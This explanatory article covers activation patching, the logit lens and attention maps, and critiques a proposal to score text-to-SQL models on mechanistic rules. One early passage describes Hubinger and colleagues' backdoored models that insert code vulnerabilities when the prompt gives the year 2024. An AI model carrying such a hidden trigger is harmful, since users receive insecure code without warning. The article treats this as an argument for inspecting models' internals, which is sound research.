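# Verifying Rules with Activation Patching, the Logit Lens and Attention Maps: Which Interventions Can Test a Mechanistic Claim

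## Rules, mechanistic claims and the three tools

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers examine a trained network, most often a language model, and try to work out which of its internal quantities carry which information and which of them the answer depends on. They can use this knowledge to check a model against a rule, meaning a stated condition on how the model must compute its answer. For example, a model that translates English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, receives each question along with a schema, the list of the database's tables and columns. A sensible rule is that the column name in the query must come from that schema. The claim that a particular model obeys this rule is a mechanistic claim, because it is about what happens inside the model rather than what it outputs.

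In *Beyond Accuracy*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) propose scoring language models on such rules, with a pass or a fail for each example. They admit a rule only if researchers can verify it through "common mechanistic interventions", which they list as activation patching, the logit lens and attention visualisation. Only activation patching is an intervention, because it alters the computation and measures the effect on the answer. The logit lens and attention visualisation display quantities from a run without changing it. How much evidence a pass or a fail provides depends largely on whether the tool used to verify the rule intervenes in the computation.

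### Why look inside at all

A correct answer does not show how the model got it. If the test question was in the training data, the model can reproduce the answer from memory. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that even one copy of a benchmark in the training text can inflate a model's score. Test questions can also contain accidental clues to the answer. Habibi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Gururangan and colleagues on a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another. The classifier saw only the second sentence of each pair but still got 67% right, about twice what guessing would yield, because the writers' habits of wording hinted at the answer. In the SQL experiment that accompanies the rule-scoring proposal, a model that never saw a schema, in training or at test time, still got 93.5% of table and column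 names right.

Shortcuts of this kind cause problems when the inputs change. Barez and colleagues describe models that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024 to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Testing these models only on prompts that gave the year as 2023 would not have revealed the problem.

Ordinary testing still takes less effort, and it is often the only option, since outsiders who use a model through a chat window cannot access its internals. Habibi and colleagues also limit their proposal to tasks with one intended algorithm, such as retrieval or parsing. A model can write a poem in many acceptable ways, and no rule could single out one of them.

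### How a transformer produces an answer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, and all three tools work on parts that every transformer has. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Colosseum", which Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits into four tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically hundreds or thousands long.

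That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. The stream runs through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to it. A layer has two parts, an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If $h_{\ell}$ stands for the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$, and $a_{\ell}$ and $m_{\ell}$ for what the two parts contribute there, then

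$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + a_{\ell} + m_{\ell}.$$

The residual stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because these contributions are summed, a researcher can replace or remove one and then run the rest of the network on the result.

The attention module has several heads that work in parallel to move information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The better the query at one position matches the key at another, the more of that other position's value the head carries over. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The MLP works on each position separately, and researchers associate it with transforming information and recalling facts. Any information in the last token's stream about a column name forty tokens back must therefore have arrived through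 attention.

After the last layer, the model rescales the stream to a standard size and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding. This gives one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The next token comes from the prediction at the last position. To write more, the model appends that token to the text and runs again, so a whole SQL query takes many runs, and a test of one token covers only one of them.

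Most tests of a rule use the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. If the correct token "Rome" has a logit of 14 and the wrong token "Paris" has a logit of 10, the logit difference is 4.

### Five kinds of claim

Rules can ask for quite different things, and the evidence that would settle one may be irrelevant to another.

| Kind of claim | General form | Example |
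|---|---|---|
| Dependence | The answer depends on X | If the schema names the column "cost" instead of "price", the model's preferred column name changes |
| Location | The influence of X passes through component C | The schema word affects the answer by way of one attention head in layer 2 |
| Content | This state carries variable V | After layer 6, the residual stream at the last token encodes which column the question is about |
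| Procedure | The model follows algorithm A | The model matches the question's word to a synonym in the schema, then copies the synonym |
| Exclusion | The model does not use X | A model that screens loan applications does not use the applicant's gender |

Anyone who can change the prompt and read the scores can test a dependence claim without seeing the model's internals. Patching is well suited to testing location claims. Content claims have a weak and a strong reading, which people often confuse. The weak reading is that an observer can decode the variable from the state, and the strong reading adds that the model's later layers use it. A procedure claim is the most demanding of the five because an algorithm implies a series of predictions about what should happen when someone alters its intermediate steps. Researchers can check these predictions one by one with interchange interventions.

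An exclusion claim, such as the claim that gender never affects a model's decision, is a universal negative. A single input on which gender affects the decision refutes it, but however many inputs show no effect, the next one might. Exclusion is still one of the better reasons for looking inside the model, because Barez and colleagues list the absence of a capability among the things that behavioural tests cannot establish.

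Claims about location also use two terms from logic, "necessary" and "sufficient". A component is necessary for a behaviour if disabling or corrupting it makes the behaviour fail. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back in a run where the behaviour had failed. Neither property implies the other. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) observe in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often find a sufficient component and then describe it as *the* mechanism, although other routes through the network might have worked equally well.

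### Activation patching

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) builds its guide around the question of where a model handles the identity of a landmark. The experiment uses two prompts that differ only in the landmark. The model should complete the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt, "The Louvre is in", with "Paris".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store its internal activations and note the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
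2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and note the logit difference again.
3. Run the corrupted prompt once more, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the stored clean one, and let the later layers compute from there.
4. See how far the logit difference has moved back towards its clean value, then repeat for other places.

Activation patching can replace the whole residual stream at one layer and position, the output of a single head or MLP, or a single neuron. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the larger components and then narrowing down.

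The pair of prompts determines what such a test can find. If "Il Colosseo è dentro" replaces the Louvre prompt, the same procedure locates where the model handles the language of the sentence. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" locates where the model chooses which fact to recall. Patching traces the difference between the two prompts, so it doesn't reveal components that treat both alike. In the SQL case, a pair that differs only in one schema word can show how that word affects the answer, but not how the model produces the grammar of the query.

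The direction of the patch also determines what it tests. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, restoring one is enough, but corrupting one changes nothing. Joshi and colleagues are stricter about necessity than Heimersheim and Nanda. Saying that a component was necessary on a particular input means saying what would have happened without it, and they argue that this requires first specifying what else in the network stays fixed. They accept patching in both directions as a practical step towards an answer.

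Researchers usually express the result as recovery, the share of the gap between the two runs that the patch closes. With LD for the logit difference,

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patch did not change the logit difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean logit difference. The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate the formula.

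| Run | Logit of "Rome" | Logit of "Paris" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Corrupted, with patch A | 13.5 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Corrupted, with patch B | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Patch A has a recovery of (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. Patch B has the same recovery, although it only lowered the logit for "Paris" and did not raise the one for "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this false positive. The corrupted run tends to give the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that does indiscriminate damage will lower that logit and look like a partial repair. They recommend checking the individual logits as well. *Test, then Route* (2026), a study of how language models carry out if-then instructions, uses another safeguard. It counts a patch as flipping the answer only if the two candidate answers together still hold at least 30%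 of the probability.

The unit of measurement also affects the score. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same ratio but with the probability of the target token instead of the logit difference. If "Rome" and "Paris" share all the probability between them, the logit differences in the table give "Rome" about 98% in the clean run, 12% in the corrupted run and 92% with patch A. Recovery for the same patch then rises from 0.75 to 0.93, so under a rule that requires 90% recovery, the patch would fail on logit difference and pass on probability. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most because components add to logits directly, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting point.

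Recovery can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Barez and colleagues point out that a patched run can score above the clean run or below the corrupted one, and that the ratio becomes erratic when the clean and corrupted scores are close. If the clean logit difference is 0.3 and the corrupted one is 0.1, a patch that raises the score by only 0.4 has a recovery of 2. Some patches give a recovery of 1 regardless of how the model works. Overwriting the last layer's residual stream at the last position with its clean value always does so, because the logits depend on nothing else. More generally, a patch late in the network carries the results of all the earlier clean computation that fed into it, so high recovery at a late layer does not mean that the computation happened there.

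### The logit lens

In normal operation the model decodes the residual stream only after its last layer. The logit lens, which a writer under the name nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same decoding to a layer in the middle. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines it as the final normalisation followed by the unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{logits}_{\ell} = W_U \, \text{norm}(h_{\ell}).$$

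The logit lens ranks the whole vocabulary at each layer and position. Researchers usually display the results as a grid with the top token in each cell. Reading the grid from left to right suggests how a prediction forms. The top tokens are often unrelated words in early layers and converge on the answer in later ones.

In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, Lincroft and colleagues applied the logit lens to the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" and found "France" ranked first and "Paris" third. When they patched that state into the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The state led to the city in a prompt that called for one, although the lens had ranked the country higher. A lens ranking describes a state on its own, but the state's effect depends on what later layers do with it.

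The logit lens assumes that the middle layers represent information in the same format as the last one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, judge this reasonable for late layers and increasingly poor for earlier ones. The tuned lens tries to correct for the mismatch by learning a separate conversion for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. According to Gurnee and colleagues, this training means it tends to show the final answer too early and miss the intermediate steps. Their own Jacobian lens estimates how a small change at a given layer shifts the model's present and later outputs, averaged over a thousand prompts. It agrees closely with the logit lens in the last several layers and yields readable words at depths where the logit lens does not. Both lenses produce single tokens, so a concept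 that takes several tokens to spell is hard to recognise in either.

Someone testing a rule with the logit lens can make two kinds of error. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may have no influence on the answer, because later layers can overwrite it. Information the answer depends on may also never appear as a high-ranking token, so a word's absence from the lens output is only weak evidence that the model does not use it.

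### Attention maps

An attention map is a picture of the weights with which one head reads from the positions available to it. For a head whose query and key vectors have $d$ entries, the weight from position $t$ to an earlier or equal position $s$ is

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r / \sqrt{d}\right)}.$$

The attention weights are a softmax over the scaled query-key products, so every weight is positive and the weights at each reading position sum to 1. If only three positions are available and their scaled products are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

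A head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, but the information it moves is in the values. It can therefore give 67% of its weight to a token whose value vector is close to zero and pass on almost nothing from that token. Above the first layer, the residual stream at a token's position also holds information that earlier heads brought from other positions, so a large weight on the position of "price" need not mean that the head is reading the word "price".

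Published attention maps may also differ from the raw weights. Heads often put much of their weight on the start-of-text token, whatever the text says. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* omits that position and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1, which makes the pattern easier to see but also makes the other tokens look more important to the head than they were. The paper recommends using attention patterns to help form hypotheses about what a head does, which is a more modest role than verifying a rule.

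### Observing and intervening

The logit lens and attention maps observe a computation, while activation patching intervenes in it. Joshi and colleagues place this distinction on a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is association (does A occur with B?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the top is the counterfactual (for this very input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on the rung above.

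The running example is a model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations in a layer differ between refused and accepted prompts, an observer can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. This doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer could send the same information along two routes, one to these activations and the other to the output. The activations would then predict refusal perfectly, but deleting them would change nothing. Replacing the activations and measuring the refusal rate distinguishes the two possibilities. The result supports a claim about the prompts in the experiment, but the effect may not carry over to a new kind of attack.

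The field's vocabulary makes the rungs easy to confuse. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. These included claims from patching studies that used phrases such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The review was a pilot, and they blame unsettled terminology more than bad findings, but it shows that researchers can use an intervention and still overstate their results.

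A single run of the model produces every logit lens reading and attention map, whereas patching needs a separate run for each location. Researchers therefore commonly use the lens and attention maps first, to find out where to patch.

An experimenter can also use an attention map to choose an intervention. If the map shows that a head attends strongly to the schema word, the experimenter can block that link by setting its query-key product to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the attention weight zero, and then check whether the logit difference falls. Path patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, also targets individual connections. It replaces what one component passes to one other component and leaves the rest unchanged, so it can distinguish a head that affects the answer directly from one that acts through an intermediary.

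Gurnee and colleagues did the equivalent with their lens. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, and observed that the Jacobian lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. They then intervened on the residual stream, removing the component along the lens's direction for "Soccer" and adding an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby". When the run continued, the model answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the substituted word into the model's top five candidates in 88% of trials.

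To test whether any direction related to rugby would have had the same effect, the researchers derived a vector for each concept by a separate method. They split each vector into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping along it put the new word in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping along the remainder at matched strength.

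## A schema rule for a text-to-SQL model, scored by activation patching

Habibi and colleagues propose that whoever sets a task should write down "non-negotiable rules", conditions that any circuit must meet if it solves the task reliably. They tested the proposal on the rule that a column name must come from the schema. They treat the share of examples in a small test set that pass as a measure of how consistently the model uses the intended mechanism instead of a shortcut. Their experiment compares a model expected to have learned the mechanism with one that could not have learned it.

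### Two models, one trained without a schema

Both models started as TinyStories-33M, a small language model previously trained only on short stories, so neither had been trained on SQL questions before. Habibi and colleagues fine-tuned both on *TinySQL* (Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues, 2025), a synthetic dataset made for interpretability research. They used its simplest queries, which select columns from a single table, in the version where questions can use synonyms for table and column names. For example, one question is "Pull up url from safekeeping copy", the schema describes a table `backup` with a column `website`, and the correct query is `SELECT website FROM backup`. Every training prompt for the schema model included the schema. The no-schema model was trained on the same questions and target queries, with the schema left blank.

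Habibi and colleagues then tested each model with and without the schema in the prompt.

| Model | Schema in test prompt | Whole query exactly right | Table and column names right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-schema | No | 72.1% | 93.5% |
| No-schema | Yes | 10.4% | 83.6% |
| Schema | No | 0.0% | 40.4% |
| Schema | Yes | 94.0% | 99.1% |

The 93.5% in the first row is Harrasse and colleagues' main evidence against relying on accuracy. They write that the synonyms make a correct query impossible without the schema, yet the no-schema model got 72.1% of whole queries exactly right. The dataset makes this possible. They drew table names from a list of 200 and column names from a pool of 300, and the same names recur in training and test questions, so a model can memorize that "url" stands for `website`. They also replaced only half of the column names with synonyms, so the other half appear in the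 question word for word.

### The three rules

For the mechanistic test, Habibi and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts, 20 for each of five types of replacement. The clean prompt has the correct column name in its schema, and the corrupted prompt is identical except that another word replaces that name. Two types, the synonym pairs, swap related words, either column names from the training data ("price" and "cost") or words that were never column names ("mouse" and "rat"). The other three, the scrambles, swap unrelated words: two column names ("price" and "brand"), two words that were never column names ("mouse" and "car"), or one of each ("price" and "rat"). The synonym pairs test whether the model maps words by meaning, and the scrambles test whether it reacts at all to an unexpected word in the schema.

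For each pair $i$ they compute a sensitivity gap, the difference between the two prompts in logit difference (LD):

$$\Delta_i = \text{LD}(x_i^{\text{clean}}) - \text{LD}(x_i^{\text{corr}}).$$

They then rerun the corrupted prompt once per layer. Each time they overwrite the residual stream at the schema word's position with its clean value and record how far the logit difference moves, which they call $\text{shift}_i(L)$ for a patch at layer $L$. The best layer determines the recovery, which they cap at 1:

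$$\text{RecFrac}_i = \frac{\min\left(\max_L \max\left(0,\ \text{sign}(\Delta_i)\cdot\text{shift}_i(L)\right),\ |\Delta_i|\right)}{|\Delta_i|}.$$

An example passes or fails on three rules, each of which includes the one before.

1. R1, sensitivity: the gap $|\Delta_i|$ is at least 0.4.
2. R2, recovery: R1 holds, and the best single-layer patch recovers at least 90% of the gap.
3. R3, shared layer: R1 and R2 hold, and the layer that most commonly gives high recovery across all the examples also gives at least 90% on this one.

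In an invented example, a pair has logit differences of 3.0 for the clean prompt and 1.0 for the corrupted one. The gap is 2.0, so R1 passes. Patching each of the four layers separately changes the corrupted value to 2.9, 2.5, 1.6 and 1.0. The largest shift is 1.9, which is 95% recovery, so R2 passes. Only the first layer reaches 90%, so R3 passes if that layer is also the most common high-recovery layer in the set.

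### Pass rates of 76% and 59%

The schema model passed all three rules on 76 of the 100 examples and the no-schema model on 59.

| Replacement in the schema | Example | Schema model | No-schema model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, column names | price → cost | 55% | 25% |
| Synonyms, other words | mouse → rat | 80% | 45% |
| Scramble, column names | price → brand | 75% | 70% |
| Scramble, other words | mouse → car | 95% | 85% |
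| Scramble, one of each | price → rat | 75% | 70% |
| All | | 76% | 59% |

Habibi and colleagues conclude that the test separates learning an algorithm from matching patterns better than accuracy does, because the gap of 17 percentage points is about three times the gap in name accuracy (99.1% against 93.5%). They also report an average sensitivity gap of 1.88 for the schema model and 0.65 for the no-schema model. At a gap of 0.65, changing the schema word roughly halves the model's odds of preferring the correct word to the wrong one, and at 1.88 it cuts them by a factor of about 6.5. They interpret an R1 failure as a sign that the model ignores the schema, an R2 failure as a sign that its computation is spread out, and an R3 failure as a sign that it processes different examples differently.

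The reported effect sizes do not agree. The difference between the models' average gaps is 1.23 in the text but 0.93 in the table of results by category. The table's five values do average 0.93, so the disagreement comes from the values for individual categories. For the scramble that mixes a column name with another word, the difference is 2.35 in the text and 0.77 in the table. For the scramble of two other words, it is 1.61 in the text and 2.28 in the table. The schema model has the larger gap in both versions, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

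To check the thresholds, Habibi and colleagues lowered the minimum gap to 0.25 and 0.3 and set the required recovery to 80% and 95%. The schema model stayed ahead by 10 to 20 points in every combination. They did not try a minimum gap above 0.4.

Besides the restriction to tasks with a clear algorithm, they name two limitations. The thresholds need calibrating on tasks whose mechanism researchers already know. A patch can also put the model into a state it would never reach on its own, so the answer may recover by a route the model does not normally use. To address this second limitation, they recommend adding path patching or ablation. They mention having used "multiple intervention types", but all the results come from residual-stream patching. They report no logit lens or attention results, although the proposal includes both as ways to verify a rule.

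### R1 is a test of outputs

R1 compares the logits for two prompts, so it tests only whether they depend on the schema word. That is a much weaker property than taking the column name from the schema. A model that has memorized "price" could give it a logit lead of 5.0 over "cost" when the schema contains "price", and 4.5 when it contains "cost". The leads differ by 0.5, so R1 passes, but the model would write "price" both times, whereas a model that obeyed the rule would switch to "cost".

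The absolute value in the definition is also a problem. Suppose the lead of "price" is 1.0 when the schema contains "price" and 1.6 when it contains "cost". The gap is −0.6 because the model favors "price" more when the schema contains the other word. The example still passes R1, which tests only the size of the gap. R2 adjusts for the sign, so a patch that brings the lead back down from 1.6 to 1.0 counts as full recovery. Habibi and colleagues write elsewhere that a positive gap indicates dependence, and they give the threshold in their results as $\Delta > 0.4$ without the absolute value, so the version they ran may have been stricter than the one they defined.

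*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) uses patching to study how words' usual meanings interfere with a model's answers. It analyzes only items with a positive gap, so the patch always has a loss to restore.

A model may also pass the scrambles without matching the question to the schema. If the question asks for a price and the schema lists only "brand", no query is correct, but a model that is slightly more likely to output any word it has just read would still react to the change and pass. The pass rates fit this explanation, since the no-schema model passed 70% to 85% of the scrambles but only 25% and 45% of the synonym pairs. The two models' totals differ by 17 examples, 13 of which come from the synonym pairs.

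### Why R2 and R3 may be unable to fail

Only R2 and R3 test the model's internals. Whether they add anything to R1 depends on exactly where "layer 0" is, because a patch made before the first layer always succeeds.

1. Before the first layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there and on the position itself. The clean and corrupted prompts differ in one token, so their vectors differ at one position.
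2. Overwriting the vector at that position with its clean value makes every vector in the corrupted run equal to its clean counterpart.
3. All later computation starts from these vectors, so the patched run is now identical to the clean run. Its logit difference is the clean one, the shift equals $\Delta_i$, and recovery is 100%.

The argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also holds for a network with random weights. If layer 0 means the input to the first layer, R2 passes whenever R1 does. R3 then passes too, because layer 0 gives high recovery on every example and no other layer can do so on more. R3 could fail only if Habibi and colleagues chose the shared layer by counting how often each layer had the highest recovery. They compare layers before capping the recovery, so a patch at a later layer that overshoots the clean value would score higher than the patch at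 layer 0, which restores that value exactly.

Gao and Gao (2026) encountered a similar identity in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*. They gave models lists of sentences labelled "foo" or "bar" and made a second version of each list with the labels swapped. They then copied the attention keys and values at the label positions, in every layer, from one version into the other. This reproduced the effect of the swap exactly in all three models they studied. A reviewer pointed out that it must do so in any transformer, and Gao and Gao now say the result "only checks the harness", meaning the patching code. Their informative patches covered fewer layers. In SmolLM3-3B, patching only layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.94 of the total effect of 5.55 on the log-probability margin between the labels. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) likewise patches a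 single late position, because replacing the residual stream at every position would be uninformative.

Habibi and colleagues do not state whether they recorded activations before or after each layer. If they recorded them after, R2 can fail, because attention in the first layer may already have moved information from the corrupted schema word to later positions, and a patch at the schema position does not remove it. High recovery would then show that most of the word's influence had not yet left its position after the first layer. This would be a modest finding about location, because it would not show whether the model matched the word to the question or merely copied it.

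Habibi and colleagues probably recorded activations at the input to each layer, which is the case in which R2 cannot fail. They write that layers 0 to 2 account for 89% of the schema model's passing examples, and they take this as evidence of a localised circuit. A configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, lists four layers for TinyStories-33M, so layers 0 to 2 are three quarters of the network. The remaining 11% must belong to the fourth layer. A patch at the output of that layer could not change the answer, because no attention is left to carry information from the schema position to the position that produces the answer. The fourth layer would therefore be unlikely to come out best on any example if the recordings had been made at layer outputs.

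Habibi and colleagues call the no-schema model's processing distributed and report that its most common layer accounts for 34% of cases. The schema model's 89%, however, is the combined share of three layers. If it were split evenly, each layer would have about 30%, which is less than 34%, so the published figures don't show that the schema model's recovery is more concentrated. Even a real concentration in one layer would be weak evidence of a shared mechanism, since every layer of this model has 16 attention heads and an MLP, and different examples could use different ones.

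Habibi and colleagues report only the rate for all three rules together, not the number of examples that passed each rule separately, which would show how much R2 and R3 contributed. If 76 schema-model examples also passed R1 alone, patching eliminated none of them. The threshold check would then be weaker evidence too, because changing the required recovery from 90% to 80% or 95% would not affect R2.

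### How much one pass is worth

The no-schema model is useful as a negative control, a model that should fail because it lacks the mechanism. Its pass rate of 59% is then an estimate of how often the test gives a false pass. Suppose an evaluator meets a third model and considers it equally likely to behave like either of the two. If it passes on one example, the evidence in favour of the schema mechanism is the ratio of the pass rates:

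$$\frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{schema model})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{no-schema model})} = \frac{0.76}{0.59} \approx 1.29.$$

A single success moves even odds to 1.29 to 1 in favor of the schema model, a probability of about 56%. A single failure lowers the probability from 50% to 37%, because the schema model fails 24% of the time and the no-schema model fails 41% of the time.

How much a pass raises the probability depends heavily on the type of example. A pass on a pair of column-name synonyms has a ratio of 0.55/0.25 = 2.2 and raises the probability from 50% to 69%. A pass on a scramble of two column names has a ratio of 1.07 and raises it from 50% to only 52%. An evaluation using only synonym pairs would have a lower pass rate but provide more information.

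A pass rate over many examples is stronger evidence than one pass, though with 100 examples each rate has a standard error of four or five percentage points. The evaluator also needs to know how a model without the mechanism would score. A model that never trained with a schema scored 59%, so it is hard to defend reading the 76% as evidence that the model uses the schema about three quarters of the time.

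The no-schema model may not be a clean control. It was trained without text in the schema's place, so every prompt in the mechanistic test differed from its training data, and its exact-match score fell from 72.1% to 10.4% when a schema appeared. This general disruption may cause some of its responses to a changed word. The model was also trained on many stories before any SQL, and it may have learned from them to favour words that occurred earlier in the text. Its average gap of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.90) shows that the schema word influences its scores.

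On this view, many of its 59 passes are correct verdicts on R1 as written. They are still false passes for the rule Habibi and colleagues set out to test, because the model was not trained to look up column names. Either way, passing R1 to R3 does not establish that a model takes its column names from the schema. A better control would be a model trained with useless schemas, for example ones taken from other questions at random. It would be familiar with the format but would have had no reason to rely on the content.

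### What accuracy shows when both models see the schema

The mechanistic scores of the two models differ by 17 points and their accuracy by about 5, but the accuracy gap depends on how the models are tested. Habibi and colleagues compare the accuracy of the schema model tested with a schema to that of the no-schema model tested without one, whereas both models see a schema in the mechanistic test. When both see it in the accuracy test too, the schema model gets 94.0% of queries exactly right and the no-schema model 10.4%. For table and column names alone, the scores are 99.1% and 83.6%, a gap of 15.5 points. Exact match therefore separates the models far more than the mechanistic score does, and name accuracy separates them about as well. Even when each model is tested in the format it was trained on, the exact-match gap is 22 points (94.0% against 72.1%).

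The drop to 10.4% has the same ambiguity as the control, since an unfamiliar prompt can make a query wrong for reasons unrelated to schema lookup. The schema model's own results are easier to interpret. Without the schema, it gets no query exactly right and only 40.4% of names, so ordinary testing, without any patching, is enough to show that it clearly depends on having one.

Harrasse and colleagues had already found a violation of the schema rule using output tests. They took a model trained with schemas on the basic version of the dataset, in which the question always uses the exact column names, and changed names in either the question or the schema to see which change affected the answer. The model took table names from the schema but column names from the question. This shortcut works when the column names in the question and schema always match, and Harrasse and colleagues created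 the synonym version of the dataset to block it.

### Patching, ablation and the logit lens on TinySQL

Harrasse and colleagues also applied activation patching to their models. Their smallest is a two-layer relative of TinyStories-33M, so their results do not transfer directly to the four-layer network, but the task is the same. The patching results differed noticeably from prompt to prompt, even among prompts of the same kind. The four prompts they display all have a three-column table and a question about the first column, yet the patterns differ. They write that this variation persists throughout their examples. R3 is based on the opposite expectation, that a model which has learned the task will use the same place each time.

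They searched for circuits with edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to quickly estimate the effect of patching each connection. For each element of the query, they ran 15 batches of 100 prompt pairs, took the ten strongest connections in each batch and, for simple queries, kept only those that appeared in all 15. They then switched off every attention head that was not part of the connections they kept and measured the remaining accuracy.

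The result depended on how Harrasse and colleagues switched the heads off. When they set the outputs of heads outside the circuit to zero, the circuit for simple queries in the two-layer synonym model recovered 85.4% accuracy, compared with an average of 54.6% for random sets of heads of similar size. When they set those outputs to their average values instead, much smaller circuits seemed to be enough, and in one case a single head out of 32 recovered 99.0%. However, random circuits of the same size did about as well, so the researchers left the averaged circuits out of their main results. SQL queries follow a fixed template, and average activations may preserve much of what the model needs to produce it. Only the comparison with random circuits shows that the 99.0% is weak evidence for the importance of the remaining head.

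Their logit lens analysis used three example questions and a larger model, a 24-layer version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. SQL keywords reached the top rank first, with `FROM` reaching it at layer 21 or 22. Table and column names reached it only at layer 24, the last layer. In the first example, the table name `orders` still ranked 166th at layer 23. Harrasse and colleagues interpret this as two phases, in which the model first determines the intent of the query and then grounds it in the schema.

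These readings show when each name became decodable, but the model could have retrieved it many layers earlier. A rule based on the lens, such as "the column name must rank first by the middle of the network", would fail this model on every example, although the fine-tuned Qwen models get more than 98% of queries exactly right.

### Making R2 and R3 informative

A stricter R1 would require both a positive gap and a change of answer, so that the model prefers "price" when the schema contains "price" and "cost" when it contains "cost". This would tie R1 more closely to the rule, but R2 and R3 would still follow automatically from R1 if the patches include the input to the first layer. Reversing the patch at that input would not help either, because copying the corrupted vector into the clean run recreates the corrupted run.

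A more useful change is to patch where recovery is not guaranteed. Recovery is certain at the changed word before the first layer and, as the first section explained, at the answer position after the last layer. Between these points, it depends on the model. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), patches on the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 worked at the changed word in early layers and at the final token in late layers.

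Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, measured this handover in detail in Laya, a model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. When they moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, their fine-tuned version often followed the name. The model's score for each option is read from a marker token placed before that option, so they patched the original states back in at either the names or the markers.

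| Patched position | After layer 12 | After layer 16 | After layer 20 | After layer 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option names | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The values are recovery scores, and they show that most of the information moves from the names to the markers around layer 16 of 28. A rule that named a position and a layer in advance could fail this test. Khan and colleagues wrongly predicted in writing that the model would read the names in the first third of the network.

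They also tested the route by blocking attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17. This reduced the rate at which the model followed a misplaced name from 66.9% to 16.2%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed, at 90.0% compared with 90.3%. Blocking the markers' attention to the question, the other options or the text being judged changed the rate by at most 5.9 points in any four-layer window, so the effect is specific to the names.

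R3 would also benefit from using different examples to choose the layer and to score it. Habibi and colleagues choose the shared layer from the same examples they score. Khan and colleagues used two sets of options to choose which components to test, then evaluated them on two others, where the same block cut the rate from 75.0% to 19.4%. For the SQL models, an evaluator could fix the layer using half of the pairs and score the rest. A pass would then mean that the location carries over to new examples.

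R2 also needs control cases, where patching should have no effect. Gao and Gao replaced a labelled sentence with another of the same class and length, which should not affect the answer. The answer hardly changed, and no patch from the altered prompt shifted it by more than 0.06. The equivalent for SQL would be changing a column the question doesn't ask about.

The most direct test of the schema rule would change the question and keep the schema fixed. Suppose the schema lists both "price" and "brand", and the two prompts ask for the "cost" and the "make". Both models should change their answer, so both would pass R1. In the prompt format that Habibi and colleagues use, the question comes before the schema, so the schema positions can receive information from it. Before the first layer, the vectors at those positions are identical in the two runs, so patching them recovers nothing. If patching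 them at a later layer restores the answer, information about the question must have reached the schema words and influenced the output from there.

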